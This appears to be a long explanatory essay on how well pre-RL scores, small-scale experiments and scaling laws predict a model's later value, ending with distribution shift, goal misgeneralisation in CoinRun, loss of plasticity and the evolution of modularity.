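Qwen3 had mastered the separate skills but learned nothing from RL until it had seen some combinations of them. Gemma was an exception. It improved with RL even though it had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes gave RL something to reinforce. Pass@64 on the test problems had underestimated Gemma's ability to improve because RL uses the training problems instead.

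Tests of separate skills could also mislead in the opposite direction. Other models had learned the adding operation only from 300 combined examples. They almost always failed to perform it alone but sometimes used it correctly inside a longer problem. RL raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that measuring separate skills improves on prediction from pass@k alone.

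### When the earlier score is a good guide

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found a much closer relationship between scores before and after RL. They pretrained a one-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL directly to checkpoints saved along the way. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both school-level and competition-level mathematics. They suggest using the score before RL as a low-compute test of whether RL will work.

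RL also worked surprisingly early, raising pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18% on a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL. However, some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve at all, and the reported scores exclude them. The scores therefore overstate how reliably RL improves the earliest checkpoints.

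The finding conflicts less with the others than it may seem to. A checkpoint at 50 billion tokens is far better than one at 4 billion in almost every respect, so nearly any measurement would rank the two correctly. Kang and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed only in their fine-tuning, which is closer to the choice a laboratory faces just before RL. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 50 tokens per weight, a fiftieth of the amount at which OLMo-1B's decline began, so they could not have observed overtraining. And pass@k with several attempts is the same kind of measurement that worked well for Kang and colleagues.

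Predicting which model will score highest after RL is also different from predicting which will improve most. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a four-billion-weight model on the same text. It scored higher than the smaller one on competition mathematics before and after RL, but RL improved its score no more than it improved the smaller model's. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics to the small model's pretraining substantially increased the improvement from RL. A laboratory that plans to spend heavily on RL might therefore do better to change the pretraining data than to enlarge the model.

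### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model's answers?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. For the second view, Qu cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that RL-trained models easily beat their base models when each gets one or a few attempts, but that the base models often catch up when both get very many. On this view, a pretrained model can already produce the correct solutions, and RL makes it produce them more often. If RL also makes other solutions rarer, the trained model could solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts.

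By contrast, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models on two functions separately and withheld their combination. RL taught the models to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. Qu's results include both patterns. RL mostly raised pass@1 when Qwen3 already solved most problems, since pass@64 had little room to grow, but it raised both metrics when Qwen3 solved few.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the narrowing comes from the SFT that normally precedes RL. When they applied RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint, pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K both rose. When they applied SFT first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They hypothesize that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, so RL refined those solutions and gave the model less incentive to explore.

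Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts to allow. A base model that falls behind at 32 attempts might catch up at 1,000, so an improvement in pass@32 doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will fail 64 times in a row more than a quarter of the time, so when a problem goes from unsolved to solved after RL, the ability may have been rare rather than absent. But with very large numbers of attempts, lucky guesses start to count. If a question has 1,000 possible answers, a model that guesses at random has about a 63% chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 attempts. Qu therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the base model's successes.

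The evidence suggests that RL mostly concentrates a model's answers when the model can already solve the problems or has just studied their solutions, but that it can widen the range of problems the model can solve in a practical number of attempts when correct answers are rare but can still be found. None of these experiments shows RL succeeding where the model never produced anything to reward.

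Pass@1 doesn't reveal this narrowing, so someone choosing a model for further training can miss it. Bansal and colleagues also tried a method that averages an SFT update and an RL update at every step. Among the methods that used one worked solution per problem, it gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint they tested. But its pass@1 was lower than that of either RL or SFT alone, so a laboratory that selected on pass@1 in mathematics would have rejected it. The method also preserved the model's general abilities, whereas the methods with a separate SFT stage lowered scores on tests outside mathematics by 5 to 8 percentage points.

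### Testing a base model's potential

Pass@k works for mathematics because a program can check the answers. Medical advice or creative writing has no such check, and a base model often can't follow the request in the first place. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, get round this by asking base models to recognise a good response instead of writing one. Their test, called RuDE, works as follows:

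1. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion on a list, such as giving a safety warning or keeping to a format.
2. It then writes another of about the same length that breaks between one and five of the criteria and meets the rest.
3. A different language model checks both responses and sends back any that don't fit the specification.
4. The base model sees the pair in random order and has to identify the better one.

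The test has 28,683 pairs covering medicine, law, finance, complicated instructions, and creative writing. People who reviewed 100 of them agreed with the labels 92% of the time. On ordinary benchmarks, Li and colleagues found correlations above 0.90 between base models' scores and those of the finished, instruction-tuned versions. But scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, correlated only weakly with the finished models' results on medical questions.

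The high correlations don't show how well RuDE would separate candidates of the same size, because the base models range from 4 billion to a trillion weights and larger models tend to do better on both measures. The test may also partly measure whether a model can answer in the required format. On the easiest medical pairs, Qwen2.5-7B was right 40.7% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

Li and colleagues also ran a more direct check by giving three base models the same RL on medical questions. RuDE had ranked Qwen2.5-14B first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B last, and they finished in that order. This is encouraging because ranking by size would have put the 7B model above the 4B one, though a random ranking of three models would be right one time in six.

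A laboratory with enough compute could skip prediction and give every candidate the same further training before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed this for benchmarks, calling it train-before-test, because a model can score well on a benchmark just because it has seen similar tasks. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) developed a version that needs only one labelled example. The model first trains on that example with RL. It then answers each benchmark question many times and earns a reward when an answer matches its most common answer to that question, so it never sees the benchmark's correct answers.

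Wang and Heckel's results show that a model's current score can greatly understate how well it will perform after more training. In published results, models that other groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by an average of 27 percentage points on mathematics. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models, including the original, the same short training, the gap almost vanished, and the original beat some of the fine-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, which had learned from a much stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent lead.

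Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are actually gains in familiarity with the task. Their results could also mean that their short training gave the original model much the same thing that the other groups' RL had given the models derived from it. Either way, a laboratory planning to train further on mathematics would have lost little by starting from the original model, despite its much lower score.

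The models trained on the benchmark's own questions, though without the answers, so Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly identical. Their method's results also varied by less than 1% with the choice of labelled example. When supervised fine-tuning was used before the comparison instead, the same small model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on which dataset of worked solutions it had trained on. A ranking made after one kind of further training may therefore not hold for another, so a laboratory that wants to rank its candidates this way needs to know roughly what training will come next.

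## Do small experiments and past trends foretell what larger models can do?

A laboratory can give every candidate the same further training only while its models are small. For a very large model, it may be able to afford only one full-size run. It therefore tests datasets, architectures and training methods on small models and uses those that work best in the large one. It may also extrapolate the trend in its earlier results to estimate what the large model will be able to do.

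### How a losing recipe can overtake

Developers usually summarise such experiments with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of several models of different sizes. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a simple version:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used for training, and α determines how quickly the loss falls as C grows. E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. If two training recipes have different values of α, the one with the higher loss at small C can have the lower loss at large C.

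Suppose recipes X and Y share a floor of 2. X has an A of 1 and an α of 0.10, while Y has an A of 1.2 and an α of 0.15. Computation in the table is given as a multiple of the amount used in the smallest experiment.

| Computation | Loss with X | Loss with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 2.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 2.30 |

The curves cross where C^0.05 equals 1.2, at about 38 times the scale of the smallest experiment. A laboratory that ran both recipes at 1 and at 10 would find X better both times, but the shrinking gap would be a sign that X might lose its lead at larger scales.

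The crossing point is very sensitive to the numbers in the formula. If Y's α were 0.13 instead of 0.15, the curves would cross at about 440. With α still at 0.15 but a floor of 2.1, Y would not catch up until about 21,000 and would fall behind again after about a million.

Curves like these cross in practice too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by how useful they were likely to be and varied how many of them the model trained on. In small runs, keeping only the top 3% of the text gave the highest accuracy on ten benchmarks. With more computation, keeping 10% was better, and the fitted curves predict that 30% will be best beyond about 10²³ arithmetic operations. The best percentage follows

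F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by about 1.8. The paper suggests that small models need more selective data, while larger ones can learn from text that is noisier but more varied. A laboratory that chose its filter on small models would therefore filter too strictly for a large one. The runs behind the scaling laws used at most about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the figure of 30% is itself an extrapolation.

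### Choosing datasets with small models

Crossings would matter less if they were rare among the recipes developers compare. To find out, Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on 25 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at a billion weights. They compared datasets at that size by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, over three complete training runs.

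Comparing models with 150 million weights identified the better dataset for a full-size model in about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the computation of a full-size run. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. In the bell-curve model, 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, which is higher than the 0.66 between Llama 3's scores before and after reinforcement learning. Many of the errors were probably between datasets that were almost equally good. Scores from repeated full-size runs on the same dataset could have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on most tests.

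Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same amount of compute. Scaling laws could in principle predict when the trends for two datasets will cross, which a single-size ranking cannot do. The researchers saw the trends cross frequently but found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. A laboratory choosing among datasets would therefore do about as well to use its compute on one larger set of small runs as on estimating trends across sizes.

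Some of the remaining errors may come from training every dataset with the same settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that a laboratory tunes the learning rate of its final run to the dataset it has chosen. They trained a model with 125 million weights on a well-known web dataset and on a version with more of its duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one.

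Their explanation comes from a single step of gradient descent. With a learning rate of η, a step on a dataset reduces the loss by about

gη − cη²

where g measures how well the dataset's gradient agrees with the gradient of the test loss, and c how much the curvature of the loss takes back. If dataset P has a g of 1 and a c of 3, and dataset Q has a g of 0.8 and a c of 1, P gives the bigger reduction at any η below 0.1 and Q at any η above it.

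Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a tiny learning rate, so that the curvature term hardly matters. They ranked 23 datasets using a small model and compared the result with the ranking from a billion-weight model whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. At a standard learning rate, the two rankings disagreed badly. When they cut the small model's rate to a thirtieth of that, the rank correlation rose above 0.95.

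The one-step calculation doesn't explain why the tiny rate should give the right ranking. In the example, Q is better if each dataset gets its own best learning rate (a reduction of 0.16 against 0.08), but a tiny rate favours P. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments and on a proof for a simplified kind of very wide network. The correlation is also for loss on one collection of validation text, and the datasets might rank differently on another.

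### An advantage that may shrink with size

Training methods raise the same difficulty. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and most large language models have used one called AdamW. Several newer optimisers were claimed to reach the same loss in half the training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives to AdamW, each carefully tuned, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They defined an optimiser's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the number the optimiser used.

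Wen and colleagues found no alternative optimizer that was twice as fast as AdamW. Many of the original comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW, and changing only its learning rate could make it up to twice as fast on a small model. The best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion weights but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, their lower loss no longer led to better scores on other benchmarks. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, but Wen and colleagues did not train a model that large.

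They also found that the ranking of optimisers could reverse during a run as the learning rate fell. The best optimiser depended on the amount of data too. Muon did best when models trained on relatively little text for their size, but Soap and Kron overtook it when there was at least eight times as much. A laboratory that compared optimisers only on short runs would have chosen Muon.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage must shrink. They argue that the larger models had worse settings, because tuning a large model as thoroughly as a small one takes too much compute. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate as a network gets wider, so that each step changes a layer's output by about the same amount, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. Muon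 and two related optimisers kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights with these rules, but the speed-up soon disappeared with incorrect ones.

Even slightly wrong settings could easily have this effect, because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computation. If loss falls as C^−α, where C is the amount of computation, a small proportional change in loss corresponds to a proportional change in computation about 1/α times as large. With an α of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in computation. A speed-up of 1.4 then corresponds to a loss about 1.7% lower, and a speed-up of 1.1 to a loss about 0.5% lower. The two teams' results therefore differ by little more than 1% of the loss.

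Wen and colleagues guarded against this. They fitted formulas to predict good settings for the largest model, then checked the prediction with a full search, which found settings better by no more than 0.003 in loss. But they checked only AdamW, with the smallest amount of data. If the formulas worked less well for Muon, its advantage would appear to shrink. Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, was trained successfully with a variant of Muon, which shows that the method works at that size. But there is no matching model trained with AdamW, so we can't tell whether Muon was faster.

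### How small can an experiment be?

Poor tuning can distort comparisons at a billion weights, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that even models with as few as 4 million weights follow regular scaling laws once thoroughly tuned. Models that small train in under an hour on one processor. With 4 or 16 random combinations of settings at each size, the researchers could not see a scaling law. With 64 it appeared, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of a model with 268 million weights from models no larger than 34 million.

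Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one such combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger. A laboratory that tries the same few settings at every size will therefore underestimate how well its small models can perform, and its curve of loss against model size will have the wrong slope.

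An error of this kind has already affected large models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as computing budgets grow, model size should increase much faster than training data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues say that language models built on the earlier advice were trained on too little text for their size. Later studies traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count weights and how to tune training, which affect small models most.

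Extrapolating far beyond the data is risky even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied greatly. Comparing two recipes at a great enough distance means comparing their estimated floors, so the comparison is unreliable too.

The study illustrates the problem with a choice that took researchers nearly three years to settle, whether to place a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady size, before or after its main operations. Placing them before gave a lower loss at every size tested. When the researchers fitted a separate minimum loss for each design, the curves eventually crossed, and placing the layers after gave the lower predicted loss at larger sizes. When they assumed the same minimum for both, the curves did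 not cross. They recommend placing the layers before, because that design leads where the fitted law is most reliable and is easier to tune. But most developers had already settled on that answer, so the study is a weaker test than a prediction about an open question.

Some forecasts from small runs have been accurate at much larger scales. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that predicted the performance of its 67-billion-weight model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. The paper adds that small experiments alone cannot show that a result will hold at a larger scale, so larger runs are needed to check. It also notes that scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only while the mixture of pretraining data stays the same.

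### Choosing data to resemble the tests

In all these cases, an experimenter has to choose what the small models should be good at. The study that varied its filtering, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, shows how much depends on that choice. Developers commonly adjust their filters until benchmark scores rise, and its method, BETR, makes this process explicit:

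1. A language model turns benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
2. Each question ranks the documents by similarity, and a document's score is the best rank that any question gives it.
3. A small classifier learns to predict these scores and applies them to the whole collection, so that the developers can keep the top 10% of the text.

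The questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, not from the questions used for scoring. BETR reached the same average on ten standard benchmarks with between 35% and 55% of the computation that other leading filters needed. The paper then tested finished seven-billion-weight models on 39 further benchmarks.

| How the data was chosen | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
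| To match the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Of the three, data matched to the ten benchmarks gave the best score on those benchmarks and the worst on everything else, which the paper calls a case of Goodhart's law. Narrower targets hurt performance more. In a shorter experiment, a model trained on data matched to HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, scored 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Data matched to MMLU gave 53.0%.

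The model's general ability may have fallen by less than the 2.1-point loss on the 39 other benchmarks suggests. Those benchmarks come from the evaluation suite of the team that built DCLM-Baseline. The team improved its filter by repeatedly checking it against benchmarks, so the filter may have had an advantage on these 39. Even so, a laboratory that looked only at the ten standard scores would not have noticed any loss.

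Matching data to many different benchmarks worked better on benchmarks that the developers had left out. Going from one target benchmark to five did not raise the average score on the ten standard benchmarks, but adding more targets after that raised it steadily. The paper did not check whether any of these differences lasted through later training.

### Why a smooth loss can hide a sudden ability

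We could forecast a model's pretraining loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. The loss falls gradually as models grow, but the score on a particular task can stay near zero and then rise steeply. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues documented many such cases and called them emergent abilities. Because small models all did about equally badly on these tasks, their scores gave no indication that larger models would do better.

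Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers scored the tasks could produce the jump. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, the model has the same chance p of getting each one right, and only a completely correct answer counts. The chance of success is then p¹⁰, and the loss on each step is −ln p.

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Chance of a correct answer |
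|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Roughly halving the loss from 0.69 to 0.36 raises the final score by less than 3 points, but halving it from 0.22 to 0.11 raises it by 24 points. The model's chance of getting each step right improves steadily throughout, so the larger gain in score doesn't reflect a sudden change inside the model.

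Magnusson and colleagues found that small experiments can sometimes predict which dataset will produce the better large model. On two programming tests, their small models solved so few problems that accuracy was useless for choosing between datasets. When they instead measured the probability that a small model gave to the correct solution, about 80% of their predictions for the billion-weight models were right. On several tests, they could predict this well with 0.01% of the computation used to train the large models. Measuring probability didn't help on two mathematics tests unless they also used it to judge the large models.

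The reply explains some jumps but not all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that some abilities still appear abruptly under other ways of scoring. A jump in complete answers also matters to users, even if a developer could have predicted it with a smoother measure. A user who needs a working program gains nothing from a model that gets only nine steps out of ten right.

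### How often do task scores follow a trend?

Lourie, Hu and Cho examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling on downstream tasks, meaning the tasks people use a model for after pretraining. They checked whether the score on each task was close to a straight-line function of a transformed loss. This was true for only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

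Loss can also mislead when models have trained on different data. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two pretraining datasets on a test of answering questions in a conversation. With the same models and test, one dataset looked better when they measured loss on ordinary web text, and the other when they measured it on computer code.

Some irregular trends may come from the experiment rather than the task. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models but a clearer one in another set that covered a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices. The 39% success rate therefore applies to one group of experiments, and better methods might raise it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting downstream performance as a challenge, and tries to do it without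 assuming that every task follows a fixed formula.

A laboratory can sometimes choose between models without forecasting any task score. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities at the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. This is compatible with the irregular trends, because two models can have equal scores at every loss even if nobody knows what they will score at a loss no model has reached. If the rule holds, a design that needs less computation to reach each loss also needs less to reach every ability, including untested ones.

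That would be a way to select for later value without measuring it, but Lourie and colleagues could check the rule only on tasks easy enough for small models, and they accept that it fails when the data changes. Han and colleagues' comparison of weight decay values showed that the rule also may not hold after further training.

### A wrong date or a missing question

Forecasts of abilities can get the date wrong. Suppose a task becomes possible when recipe X reaches a loss of 2.4. With an α of 0.10, this takes about 9,500 times the computation of the smallest experiment. With an α of 0.11, it takes about 4,100 times. If a laboratory's computation quadruples every year, this small error in α moves the date by about seven months. The laboratory would still know which ability to expect, and each new model would help it correct the estimate.

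A forecast can't include an ability that nobody has thought to test. More small runs or a better formula won't help, because there are no scores to fit a curve to. A smoother measure, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, doesn't help either, because someone must first write the task and its answer. Magnusson and colleagues could calculate this probability for the programming tests because the questions already existed.

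Developers can also miss an ability by testing for it before later training brings it out. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar amounts of pretraining can perform very differently because of this later training. A forecast based on pretraining alone would give them all about the same score. A more precise forecast would require knowing how developers will train the models after pretraining, which the developers may not have decided yet.

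## What happens when the environment changes after selection?

An airliner that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to fly than one with a reserve, but it has no fuel to divert if fog closes the airport. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) uses fuel as an example of a choice that looks best in normal conditions and worst in unexpected ones. An airline that chose its fuel loads by comparing their cost on a thousand clear days would choose to carry no reserve.

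A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was selected in and those it meets later. A shift can break the link between the score and the target, as fog does for the airline. It can also cause behaviours that earned the same score in training to produce different results. And a system that now needs to learn something new may have lost the ability to do so.

Lehman and colleagues describe how lenders before the mortgage crisis of 2007 wrongly assumed that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated. If ten borrowers each have an independent 5% chance of defaulting, the chance that all ten default is about one in ten trillion. If they would all default in the same recession and not otherwise, the chance is 5%. The same problem arises when a company tests one self-driving car and then puts hundreds of copies on the road, because unusual weather could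 make them all fail on the same day. In the earlier bell-curve example, a change in the environment can make the correlation between score and later value negative, and then the strictest selection does the most harm.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game that researchers built to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the character starts at the far left, obstacles kill it on contact, and the only reward comes from a coin at the far right. A program can generate as many levels as the researchers want.

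In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that is still capable can do more damage, because it can reach bad outcomes that an incapable one could not.

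The reward was correct, since the coin was worth 10 points in both training and testing. But in training, running to the end and going for the coin earned the same reward, so selection didn't favor one over the other. Which one the agent learned depended on which was easier for the network to pick up.

Putting the coin somewhere random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, even though it changed the reward very little. An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) tested a program that moved or jumped right at random, and the program collected the moved coin in 55.5% of levels. If 2% of levels have a moved coin and an agent that ignores it misses it 44.5% of the time, the agent loses roughly 0.09 points per level on average, out of a possible 10. That is under 1% of the reward, but it consistently favors agents that go for the coin.

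The 55.5% figure also shows why a raw success rate can mislead. A trained agent in the same study collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but the study suggests that the extra 3.6 points may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

How much variation an agent needs in training depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that a mouse needed more variation to learn to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Spreading the cheese over a larger region helped, but the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

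More training levels help only if they vary the feature that matters. CoinRun's levels differed in layout and difficulty, but none showed whether the agent should follow the coin or the wall. In another maze, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

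Inspecting the agent might not reveal its goal either. These agents have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The CoinRun critic gave much higher estimates near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials.

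Language models can misgeneralise from just a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test in which Gopher, a DeepMind language model, was given examples of sums with two unknown numbers. In each example, the model asked for the unknowns before giving the answer. When then given a sum with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question. The examples fitted two rules, "ask for what is missing" and "ask something before answering". One example with no unknowns would have distinguished them, but someone has to realise it is needed. The developers of a widely used chatbot face this problem with every feature that happened to stay constant in their training data.

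### Networks that stop learning

When the environment changes, developers can train the system further, provided that it can still learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks trained with standard methods gradually get worse at learning new tasks. This differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

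The main test used photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each task, a network learned to distinguish two categories, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 images. It then moved on to another pair, keeping all its weights except those in the final layer. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

| Test | What changed | Standard training | Continual backpropagation |
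|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ImageNet categories | A new pair for each task | Up to 88% correct on early tasks, near or below a simple linear model by task 2,000 | Kept its ability to learn |
| CIFAR-100, a set of small images | Five more categories at a time, up to 100 | Ahead of a freshly trained network at first, 5% behind it at the end | No loss relative to a fresh network |
| Simulated walking ant | Friction of the floor, every 2 million steps | Worse and worse after the first change | Little or no loss |

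The ant lost its ability to learn even when the friction stayed constant. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. A reinforcement learning agent's training data changes whenever its behaviour does, so the problem it has to learn can change even if its environment stays the same.

As training went on, many of the network's units went dormant, meaning they were almost never active. Others came to duplicate each other, and the weights grew. A dormant unit doesn't worsen performance on the current task, so gradient descent has no signal to revive it for a later one. Some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse.

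Continual backpropagation, the team's remedy, is ordinary training plus an occasional replacement of a little-used unit. The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of |outgoing weights|)

A unit scores low if it has little effect on the next layer. At intervals, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the CIFAR-100 test, this happened about once every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

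A new unit starts with a score of zero and would be replaced next, so the algorithm protects it for a set number of updates, 1,000 in that test. The algorithm still selects on current usefulness, but it keeps adding variation and gives new units time to become useful. Simply penalising large weights also helped in many of the tests, though in the ant test it kept the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

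Later work has looked for networks that avoid the problem and for its cause. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) shows in theory and experiments that deep linear networks, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, don't lose plasticity. But such networks can represent only linear relationships, so the paper proposes a compromise that uses sine and cosine functions. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) addresses the theory of which networks will stay plastic. It cites earlier explanations based on dormant units and on the curvature of the loss, and a 2025 proposal that combines curvature with noise.

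It's unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic test on them too expensive, and they say loss of plasticity may not occur over a small number of tasks. A model trained with pretraining, SFT and RL faces a few large changes rather than 2,000 small ones. The benefit of weight decay before fine-tuning fits their finding about small weights, but the damage that fine-tuning did to heavily pretrained models was largely a loss of old abilities, not of the ability to learn new ones.

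### When change selects for adaptability

Repeated change can also favour systems that adapt well. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated networks towards goals that kept changing but reused the same sub-problems. For example, a circuit with four inputs might have to compute whether the first two differ and the last two differ, and then, after the goal changes, whether at least one of those pairs differs. Both goals require comparing the same pairs, so a circuit with a separate module for each comparison can switch goals by changing how it combines the results.

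*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* explains that such simulations usually produce tangled networks when the goal stays constant. Even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that raise its fitness but reduce its modularity. When the goal varied, the networks evolved a module for each sub-problem and rewired quickly after each change. If each useful mutation occurs in one offspring in a thousand, a modular circuit that needs one mutation will adapt in about one offspring in a thousand, while a tangled circuit that needs three at once will adapt in about one in a billion.

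Selecting for one fixed goal therefore removed a structure that would have been valuable later, and varying the goal preserved it. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that varying goals can also make evolution dramatically faster than a constant goal does. They built a simpler model they could solve exactly, because the earlier evidence came from simulations that were hard to analyse.

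Not every kind of environmental change produces modularity. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites evolved against each other, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, or when only half of the traits took part in the conflict. The networks could still produce new traits because they had become sensitive to mutation.

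The bacteria mentioned earlier, which evolved an easily mutated stretch of DNA, are the clearest living example of selection for adaptability. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* explains why earlier experiments of this kind failed. Researchers needed to select for a trait and then against it, with both rounds of selection changing the same gene. Selecting for antibiotic resistance usually altered one gene, but selecting for sensitivity then altered another, so no single gene became better at switching.

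Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) selected bacteria for repeatedly gaining and losing the ability to produce cellulose. According to ESPCI Paris - PSL's *When Evolution Learns to Evolve*, each cycle began with a single cellulose-producing type, which had to evolve a mutant that didn't produce cellulose and then one that did. Lineages that missed a transition went extinct, and lineages that could keep switching replaced them.

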